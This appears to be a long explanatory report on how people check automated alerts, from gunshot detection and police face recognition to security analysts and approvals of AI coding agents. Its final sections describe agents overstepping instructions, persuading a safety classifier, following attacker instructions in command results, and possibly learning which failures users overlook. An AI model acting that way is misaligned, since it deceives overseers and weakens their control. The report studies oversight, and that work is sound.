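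Software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes with some groups than others, for example if cameras capture dark skin poorly in the evening. To show that Omnilert treats students equally, someone would have to compare its false alert rates between groups, because a description of what the software looks for isn't enough. Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. A finding about the software can't settle that question, because the principal made that decision.

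### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter, which Chicago used until 2024, detects gunfire with networks of microphones. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how a sound leads to a police response. Software flags a noise that resembles a gunshot and estimates its location from the time and angle at which the sound reached each sensor. A reviewer at the company, known as an acoustic expert, then listens to the recording and decides whether it was gunfire. The company advertises that police receive an alert within a minute of the shots, so the reviewer decides in seconds.

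If the reviewer confirms gunfire, the alert appears on the screens of police analysts and on officers' phones. An analyst reports it to the city's emergency centre, which dispatches officers at the same priority as a gun crime in progress. Officers with the app can also go straight to the scene.

The company's reviewers are there to filter out other sounds, such as fireworks. Like the guard who looks again at the camera picture, they judge the same evidence as the software, so a firework that sounds like a gunshot may fool them too.

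Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 confirmed alerts. They recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Records for 8,346 alerts show no outcome, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9%. The inspectors could link 1,056 alerts to documented stops of 1,740 people. Officers recovered at least one gun after 152 of those alerts.

The inspectors concluded that responses to ShotSpotter alerts rarely produce documented evidence of a gun crime. But their figures can't show how well the company's reviewers perform, because they include only the sounds that reviewers confirmed and omit those they rejected, such as fireworks.

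SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, disputes critics' reading of these numbers. *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. Officers may find nothing because they arrived late, the shooter picked up the casings or witnesses left. The company puts ShotSpotter's false positive rate at 0.5% across all customers over four years, citing Edgeworth Analytics. By the company's own analysis, ShotSpotter also alerted Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911.

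The company is right that an alert without casings is not necessarily false, so the 9.1% figure doesn't measure the system's accuracy. The 0.5% figure probably leaves out some false positives, because an alert is counted as false only if someone establishes that no shot was fired, and officers who find an empty street usually can't do that. The true error rate could lie almost anywhere between the rates these two figures imply.

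Even if every alert were correct about gunfire, an officer wouldn't know from it whom to stop. A man walking near the location five minutes later might be the shooter, a witness or somebody on his way home, and the officer can't tell which from the recording.

Newer figures from Detroit are just as hard to interpret. Ramjee and Wong (2026), in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, examined 5,853 alerts from 2018 to 2022. Police recovered a firearm after 13.63% of them and made an arrest after only two. The study is still under peer review, and Detroit's police chief credits the system with helping to solve shootings.

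### When the alerts attach to a neighbourhood

The Chicago inspectors also found that the alerts influenced officers even when they were not responding to one. The inspectors read a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not share a record number with any alert. In ten of these reports, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it.

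In one case, a man crossing the street swore at passing officers and gave them the middle finger. The officers noticed a heavy object in his pocket and wrote that, because of the many ShotSpotter alerts and gang activity nearby, they reasonably believed it could be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon. In another case, officers approached a car parked too far from the kerb in an area "known for its high volume" of alerts, patted down a passenger and found no weapon. The inspectors could identify an arrest from only one of the ten stops.

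The sample is small, and the inspectors chose it from reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, so it cannot show how common such reasoning is across the city. But it does show that alerts can influence officers after the events that caused them are over. The company's reviewer decides whether one sound was a gunshot, and some officers then treat the accumulated alerts as information about everyone who lives or walks nearby.

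Nobody can cancel an alert once it has become part of an area's reputation. When Chicago officers search a street and find nothing, they close the incident under a miscellaneous code, but the alert still adds to the total that makes the area look dangerous. At Kenwood, the cancellation could at least have reached the right person. In Chicago, a correction would have to reach every officer who remembers the area for its alerts and distinguish the alerts that led to evidence from those that didn't.

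### Chicago's search for a replacement

Mayor Brandon Johnson shut ShotSpotter down in September 2024. FOX Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* reports that he saw no evidence that it worked, thought it was expensive and believed it led to overpolicing in Black and brown neighbourhoods. An alderman who wants the technology back cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that ShotSpotter saved 85 lives a year.

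A separate University of Chicago analysis found that police response times fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had lost ShotSpotter, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The researchers cautioned that they had not shown that the removal caused the drop.

In November 2026, more than 72% of Chicago voters backed a return of gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum. Two weeks later, the city council voted 43 to 7 to demand a new contract within 30 days. CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand* explains that the measure is largely symbolic, because the only penalty for missing the deadlines is having to explain the delay. Mayor Johnson wants to finish a pilot first. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city has revised its plans so that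 all the short-listed companies, including SoundThinking, can take part.

The city could use the pilot to answer questions that the 2021 figures left open, but only if it gets the right data. Chicago does not own the data that ShotSpotter collected there, according to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council* (2026). To judge the human check, the city would need the sounds that the companies' reviewers rejected as well as those they confirmed, along with sounds from known test shots and fireworks.

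## Police officers checking face recognition matches

Police use face recognition to spot people in a passing crowd and to identify people in crime-scene images. Officers have seconds to decide whether the software is right about a face in a crowd, but they may have months with a crime-scene image. In Detroit, a crime-scene image search led to the arrest of an innocent man ten months after it had produced his photograph, so haste may not be the main reason human checks fail.

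### Forty-two matches in London

Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. The software turns each face into numbers and calculates a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each comparison. If a score passes a threshold the police have chosen, officers get an alert with both pictures.

London's Metropolitan Police tested face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six tests, which they watched from the control room and on the street. Officers in a van decided "on the balance of probability" whether a match was credible. If so, they radioed a description to colleagues, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

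Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray analysed, officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of those 22 matches were wrong and eight were right.

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that the system was "81 per cent inaccurate" and that the police attacked the findings. The 81% figure counts every unverified match as an error. The true error rate could be anywhere from 33%, if the 14 confirmed errors were the only ones, to 81%.

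The officers' performance is also uncertain, because nobody checked the identities of the people they let pass. At best, all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, and they caught 16 of 30 false matches, just over half. This count excludes the four people lost in the crowd.

More deliberation would not always have helped. In one of the eight correct cases, the officers in the van rejected the match, but colleagues on the street stopped the man anyway. In another, officers were beginning to think the two faces differed too much in age, but one of them had already left to make the stop. For two of the eight, the watchlist was out of date, which nobody could have discovered by comparing faces.

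### Deciding before the person walks away

At the first two tests, in Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. They accepted all five matches, all of which were wrong. Nobody overruled the software until midway through the third test. Standing further back would have given the staff in the van more time to check each match, but it would also have made it easier to lose the person.

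In Leicester Square in December 2018, the radio and tablets failed after an alert, so the officer reviewing the pictures ran after the man himself. He had almost no time to compare the pictures. A later comparison showed that the two men had different coloured eyes and that only the man on the watchlist had moles.

Officers in the van sometimes radioed a description while they were still deciding whether to accept a match, so that colleagues could keep the person in sight. Every time, a colleague tried to stop the person, even when the officers in the van then rejected the match. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

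In the last test, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as staff in the van. The street officers' decision settled the outcome at least five times, and they were right twice. In one of the errors, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists to a side street. Staff in the van rejected the match only after the stop. As with the gun alert at Kenwood High School, people could act on an alert without waiting for the designated reviewers.

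### Scores and the number of alerts

Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, combine the London observations with a study of similar trials in South Wales. They describe officers deferring to the software largely out of habit, though some were sceptical. In London, disagreements about whether to stop someone always ended in an attempt to stop them. In several cases a high similarity score was the deciding factor.

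Trainers in South Wales had told operators to ignore the scores and look at the faces. The London results suggest this was poor advice. In Soho and Romford, where Fussey and Murray list the score of every match, all nine people officers stopped in error had scores of 0.60 or below, while six of the eight correct matches scored higher. A threshold just above 0.60 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops but missed two correct matches. The numbers are small, and a cut-off chosen after the event always looks good, but the scores seem to have been a better guide than the officers' own comparison of the faces.

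The police set the threshold at 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended. That choice determined how many false matches officers would have to catch in a few seconds.

Officers' readiness to act also varied with the setting. The South Wales system raised 2,632 alerts over four days when Cardiff hosted the 2017 Champions League final, many of them based on poor watchlist photographs. Officers judged only 78 (3%) credible. At a concert that December, they accepted all six alerts. These rates don't show which officers checked better, because the alerts differed in quality and the study has no identity checks for South Wales. A high rejection rate may be due as much to bad alerts as to careful checking.

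Too few alerts can also be a problem. The second Stratford test produced a single alert in ten hours. Fussey and colleagues suggest that after a long, dull shift, officers may welcome an alert as a chance to act.

### Fewer false alerts since the trials

The Metropolitan Police has since raised its threshold, to 0.6 in 2020 and 0.64 in July 2024. The High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) sets out the current procedure and results. Specially trained "Engagement Officers" assess each alert and decide whether the match is viable and whether to act on it. The software blurs the faces of people who have not triggered an alert.

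False alerts are now rare. From January to early September 2024 they made up 2.1% of all alerts. Jones (2026), in *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*, gives a later figure of 0.48%, or about ten of the 2,077 alerts in a year. The officers who review alerts did not cause this fall, because an alert counts as false whether or not they act on it. A higher threshold, better software and better photographs are more likely causes.

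There were 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, and the High Court notes that four of them led to no engagement with the person. Officers engaged with the other eight people, so checking the pictures prevented at most a third of the possible mistaken stops. On the most favourable reading, officers in the trials did better, but the comparison is a little unfair because false matches that pass a higher threshold are probably closer look-alikes and harder to reject.

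Acting on nearly every alert may now be sensible, but only if the identity check during the stop is good. If officers became more sceptical and wrongly dismissed one correct match in 20, they would let about 100 people on the watchlist go in a year, and would spare at most ten people a mistaken stop.

In February 2024, face recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, to his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), officers questioned Thompson, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after looking up his brother's police record and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone.

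The passport and the police record were independent of the match, so they could reveal an error that comparing the two similar-looking brothers again might miss. But the burden was on Thompson to prove that he was not the man on the list.

The police report no arrests from false alerts in the year to September 2025. Of the ten people falsely flagged, eight were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten cases are too few to measure the software's bias, and interpreting them would require knowing the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras. A 2023 laboratory evaluation found no statistically significant difference in error rates by race, but it used a threshold of 0.6 and does not show whether the same is true on the street.

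Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the police's policy in court and lost in April 2026. The judges decided that the policy set clear enough limits on where, why and against whom officers may use the cameras. They did not rule on how well officers check matches. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Big Brother Watch is asking for donations to fund an appeal (*Facial recognition fight*).

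### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop. Detroit police investigated the theft afterwards, without having to monitor a live crowd. In the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, Hill (2020) traces how the investigation led to Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft.

In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a still from the shop's surveillance video to search a database of 49 million photographs. This kind of retrospective search usually returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. Records from Williams's later lawsuit show that the search returned 243 photographs, with an old driving licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth. The examiner judged him the best match and sent his name to Detroit. Her report stated in capital letters that it was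 an investigative lead, not a positive identification or grounds for arrest.

Detroit police then showed Williams's photograph, in a line-up with five others, to a security contractor who had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the surveillance video from which the examiner took the still, so when she picked Williams, she was repeating the comparison between his photograph and the video.

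The police used the match and the contractor's choice to obtain an arrest warrant. Williams's lawsuit argued that the application left out facts that would have weakened it, including that the image was of poor quality and that the contractor was not an eyewitness. A magistrate who saw two apparently separate identifications had little reason to suspect that both came from one video.

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he put the still next to his own face to show he was not the man in it. A detective said the computer must have got it wrong.

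That understates the role people played. The software had ranked eight photographs above Williams's, but a person chose his. Others then decided whom to show the line-up to, what to tell the magistrate and when to arrest him. They had ten months after the search to find out where he had been on the day of the theft. A video he had posted while driving home from work could have supported an alibi.

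### Why look-alikes are hard to reject

A close resemblance between a suspect's photograph and a crime-scene image is weaker evidence when the suspect was found through a face database search than when the suspect was found in some other way, such as through a fingerprint. The software picks out the most similar faces from millions, so it can find people who resemble the person in the image by coincidence. A detective who compares the two images may overlook this and feel that the resemblance can hardly be a coincidence.

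Suppose that only one person in a million looks enough like the thief to fool a careful reviewer. A detective who picked a stranger at random would be very unlikely to find such a look-alike, but a database of 49 million people would contain about 49 of them, and a good search would put them near the top of the list. The list would look just as convincing if the thief were not in the database. Better software can make the reviewer's job harder because it finds closer look-alikes.

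White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people check the lists of possible matches that such software produces. The study used a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and the faces the software had selected as most similar, and had to pick out the same person or decide that the person was not there. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's faces.

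Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Practice alone may not help because officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Specialist facial examiners with extensive training did about 20 percentage points better but still made many mistakes. The photographs were of passport quality, so a dim surveillance image should be harder to match.

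Adding a second reviewer, as EU law requires for some biometric matches, helps less if both see the same two pictures.

### What the word "match" does

Besides selecting the faces, the software usually shows the reviewer its result. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of this information on 376 volunteers, who rated how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision, "same" or "different", from a computer or a human.

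The labels shifted the volunteers' ratings by about one step on the response scale. The effect was the same whether the decision supposedly came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers trusted people less at this task. The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but not how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgements, separates these two things. In its simplest form, each pair gives the reviewer an impression of similarity x. For different people, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the same person the mean is higher by d′, which measures how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of pair apart. The reviewer calls a pair a match when x exceeds a criterion k, so that

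share of true matches accepted = Φ(d′ − k)

share of false matches accepted = Φ(−k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses invented values, with d′ fixed at 1.5 and a label that moves k by 0.5.

| Label | k | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| "Same" | 0.25 | 89% | 40% |
| "Different" | 1.25 | 60% | 11% |

The reviewer in this example looks equally carefully in all three rows, but accepts nearly twice as many false matches when the label is "same". In live use, officers see only pairs that the software has already called a possible match. Telling them to pay more attention would not correct the shift, because the label makes them more willing to accept a match without making them less careful.

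### How little the line-up added

A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion with a witness's memory. Its value as evidence depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one:

strength of a pick = P(pick | guilty) / P(pick | innocent)

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. An innocent person whom police suspect because of an anonymous tip may look no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do, so suppose the witness picks him 8% of the time. The witness is then 7.5 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, and being picked raises a suspect's chance of being guilty from 5% to 28%.

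An innocent person from a candidate list is in the line-up because he resembles the culprit, while an officer chose the others because they seemed roughly similar. If the witness picks him 50% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the same 5% rises only to 6%. These percentages are made up, but in any such line-up, the resemblance that produced the suspicion can't also count as fresh evidence for it.

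Williams's line-up was weaker than this, since the contractor had seen the thief only on video. Detroit police had much more time than officers in London, but they used it to repeat the face comparison. The London officers decided in seconds and often got the faces wrong, but the identity check after a stop could correct them because it used documents, fingerprints or police records.

### Whether a match is only a lead

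Police forces answer criticism of face recognition by saying that a match is only a lead and that officers decide what to do with it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* states that the technology "never replaces professional judgement". James Craig, Detroit's police chief when Williams was arrested, went further and said that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if used on its own.

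The argument has some support. Officers rejected 16 of 42 matches in the London trials and nearly all of those at the Champions League final. In a retrospective search, somebody must discard almost the whole candidate list, because at most one person on it can be the culprit. And when investigators follow up a lead and then drop it, there is no wrongful arrest for journalists to find.

But the number of rejections is weak evidence of whether a wrong match will get through. An examiner could discard 242 of 243 candidates and still send the police an innocent man's name. If Craig's estimate was even roughly right, almost all the protection has to come from the investigation after the match.

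That investigation does not always happen. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post article (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), reviewed 23 US police departments that kept sufficiently detailed records of their face recognition use. It found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these departments had policies that required officers to corroborate a match.

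The investigation also covered eight known wrongful arrests, including Williams's. Police could have ruled out most of the eight people with ordinary checks, such as looking into an alibi, comparing tattoos, or following up fingerprints and DNA from the scene. Few departments keep adequate records, so the share of all matches that lead to such arrests can't be calculated from the Post's figures. The figures still show that officers do not always treat a match as a lead, even when a written policy calls it one.

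### Detroit's rules and a later arrest

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and accepting new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before putting a matched person in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used it to get an arrest warrant.

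The rule on line-ups matters most, because it covers the step that made Williams's match look confirmed. A ban on arrests based on the match alone would not have protected him, because the contractor had also picked him from the line-up. The new rules still depend on what detectives accept as independent evidence. Phone records that place a suspect near the shop would qualify, but a detective's opinion that the suspect has the same build and hair as the person in the video should not, because it comes from the same pictures as the match.

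This distinction mattered in a case that WDAY News, a North Dakota broadcaster, reported in March 2026. Police in Fargo were investigating bank fraud, and face recognition pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A detective compared her photographs with the surveillance images and concluded that her features, build and hair matched. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and the police could have asked for them before arresting her.

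## Security analysts and people who approve AI agents' actions

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's networks for break-ins. Few of their alerts are emergencies, but there can be far more than anyone has time to check. People who supervise AI agents have a similar problem when they have to approve or reject dozens of actions a day. In both jobs the time pressure comes from volume, since a person could spend five minutes on any one decision if so many others weren't waiting.

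### Working through the queue

Detection software compares network activity with rules that describe attacks and raises an alert when it finds a match. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), tier 1 analysts make the first decision on each alert and tier 2 analysts investigate the serious ones.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe that first decision in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, for which two of the researchers worked as analysts at a university for about 14 months. Suppose an alert reports that a campus computer contacted a suspicious internet address. The analyst looks the address up in databases of known threats and searches the logs for the machine that contacted it. The logs give only a temporary network address, so the analyst needs another tool to identify the device and one more to find its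 owner. Only then can the analyst judge whether this was an intrusion or harmless activity that matched a rule. Most of the analyst's time goes on copying values between browser tabs, and little of it on the judgement itself.

Suppose an analyst gets 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 72 seconds for each. If a sound check takes five minutes, the analyst can check only 96 alerts, or 24%:

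share checked = length of shift / (number of alerts × time per check)

Checking all 400 would take over 33 hours, so the centre would need five analysts instead of one. Five minutes may also be too low an estimate, because two analysts at the university had median closing times of 7.6 and 9.9 minutes, even with an AI system gathering the evidence for them. At those speeds, the share one analyst could check falls to 16% or 12%.

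The analyst could instead glance at all 400 alerts for 72 seconds each. If a full check catches nine in ten attacks, fully checking 96 alerts picked at random would catch about 22% of the shift's attacks, so glancing is better if it catches more than that. Skimming can therefore be a sensible response to an impossible workload, but the records will list 400 alerts as reviewed when hardly any were checked properly.

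People seem to check every item even when nobody tells them to. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

It is hard to say how overloaded real centres are. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites figures from the security company Vectra AI, which reported in 2023 that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false. Vectra sells products meant to reduce this burden, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark exists, and gives about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation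 and nearly 1,000 for the largest. At five minutes each, 100 alerts would take one analyst slightly more than a shift.

### Alert fatigue and the Target breach

Alert fatigue, the decline in attention after many alerts that needed no action, can persist even when the queue is short. Part of this decline is reasonable, because analysts learn which alerts are usually harmless. At the university, one rule kept flagging a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts closed at least 15 of these alerts as harmless because they knew students often set up the service. But an attacker using the same service could set off the same alert.

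*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites a study in which practitioners pointed to problems such as managers' focus on metrics, and did not see false alerts as the primary issue. If a manager counts closed alerts, an analyst who spends five minutes checking one looks slow.

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in a 2014 report that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings. Citing Bloomberg Businessweek, they wrote that a security product raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed software to send out the stolen data. The product could have deleted that software automatically, but Target's team had not allowed it to. Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

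Target's staff did not act on a true alarm, unlike the Patriot crews and the police at Kenwood High School, who acted on false ones. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automating alert review, treats the breach as a case of alerts missed among too many others. That is plausible, but Target's account suggests that somebody looked at the activity and misjudged it. If so, a shorter queue might not have helped. Leaving the decision to people also removed an automatic response that might have stopped the theft.

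### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images resembling X-rayed luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The signal detection model from the section on face recognition helps explain why. There, d′ measured how well a reviewer can tell two kinds of case apart, and k was the impression needed before the reviewer says yes. If a share p of alerts are real attacks, and the reviewer wants to make as few errors as possible, the best criterion is

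k = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The table uses d′ = 1.5, as before.

| Share of alerts that are real | Best k | Attacks caught | False alerts treated as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 24% | 1% |
| 1% | 3.81 | 1% | less than 0.01% |

When only 1% of alerts are real, a reviewer who dismisses nearly everything is right about 99% of the time. Wolfe's volunteers also shifted toward dismissing more, but by much less. The best k also depends on how harmful each error is. If missing an attack is 99 times as harmful as chasing a false alert, the best k at this 1% rate is 0.75 again.

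Analysts may still learn from experience to dismiss alerts, because they soon find out when they have chased a false one, but a missed attack may stay hidden for months. *CORTEX* cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on 35 alerts, five of which were real attacks. GPT-5 classified 97.1% of the alerts correctly but missed one of the five attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) therefore reports both the share of attacks a system dismisses and the number of alerts it leaves for people. The second number is not enough by itself, because a system that dismissed every alert would leave people no work but miss every attack.

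### When a language model gives its verdict first

Banstola and colleagues built a system in which a language model looks up the evidence on an alert, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't change anything on the network. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67%.

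The analysts rejected a third of the verdicts, so they were not approving everything, but nearly all of their overrides went in one direction, as the table shows. Some of the table's entries are derived from the study's published totals.

| Verdict in the draft | Alerts | Analyst kept it | Analyst chose a less serious one | Analyst chose a more serious one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
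| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

The analysts lowered the severity of 34 verdicts and raised it for two. They kept all 38 "harmless" verdicts, where any missed attack would be. Perhaps all 38 alerts were harmless, but nobody checked them independently. The 67% agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of whether these analysts would catch an attack that the model had missed.

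Some of the overrides were clearly good. In one case, the model reported malware on a computer because the alert's documentation mentioned that malware as an example, and the analyst closed the alert as harmless. Analysts also knew things that the model couldn't look up, such as students' habits. In 26 reports, though, they deleted the model's stated uncertainty, so later readers would see a firmer conclusion than the draft's.

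At first, the analysts tried the system on only three alerts in over four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, the analysts used it on 105 more. The model could only write text, so it could not have invented a screenshot. The screenshots made the evidence quick to check, but an analyst can also attach one to a report without studying it.

A model's apparent confidence may sway less experienced people. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people who were not security analysts look for fraudulent emails or network intrusions. With help from a language model, they raised fewer false alarms on the emails and missed fewer intrusions. But they accepted its suggestions more readily when it seemed confident, whether or not it was right. Each person judged only two or three cases with its help, so the experiment can't show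 what happens after hundreds. A study of analysts in a working centre, cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, advises that such systems present evidence instead of recommendations.

Removing human review has drawbacks too. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simulation with 73 attacks. With a person reviewing every alert, the centre contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate machines and close alerts without review if its confidence was high enough, the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 a day to six. But the centre contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model dismissed some attacks as harmless. About two of the model's 16 daily actions also affected someone who had done nothing wrong.

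### How an AI agent asks for permission

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. Programmers use coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to write and test software. The user describes a task and the model chooses a first action, such as a command that deletes a file. Before running the command, the program shows the user an approval prompt. The user can allow the command, refuse it, or allow all commands of that kind without further prompts. If the user allows it, the program runs the command and passes the result to the model, which chooses the next action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default setting that requires approval for every file change and system command.

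An agent's approval request describes what the agent itself is about to do, unlike a security alert, which describes what somebody else may have done. The same model selects the action, explains it and determines which alternatives to mention. If it has mistaken a shared database for a test copy, its explanation will contain the same mistake.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier commands because they may contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions when it could see the explanations and results. A person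 who reads the agent's explanation next to the command doesn't have this protection.

Developers often rely on what the agent tells them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they tended to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time but sounded very confident.

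### How often people approve

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Finding out whether users check the prompts requires showing them a dangerous request.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers who were using Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

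This is strong evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The testers weren't risking their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Placing one dangerous prompt among dozens of harmless ones also encourages the low-prevalence effect. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but testers who reached 50 prompts may already have been hastier than the rest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in replacing the prompts, because agents that don't stop to ask get more work done.

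Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Reviewing code does not replace reviewing actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code.

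Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without looking closely, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check the agents' requests less. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

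### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can absorb them, so the person starts approving them without much thought. Because the agent also does the work, the person gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's argument about process plants and cockpits to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that if a company uses approvals to train its next model, careless approvals could reward explanations that are easy to accept and hard to question.

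Their position paper contains no experiment of its own. It cites studies that link long use of automation to weaker skills and vigilance, studies in which people relied too much on AI output, and complaints from developers. One of its sources found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is a different task from supervising an agent. The training loop and the idea that a model might learn which failures its user won't notice are both hypotheses.

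*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend that code without the agent. Tariq and colleagues, however, saw signs of learning in people who worked with a language model first and then alone, although the sessions were short.

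This evidence is mostly about people who delegate work, and they would presumably lose practice whether or not they approved each step. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so it may be tiredness that a break would cure. The claim that people stop paying attention to frequent prompts is therefore fairly well supported, and it is plausible that delegating work weakens the skills needed to check it. The claim that overseeing itself does lasting damage is the least certain.

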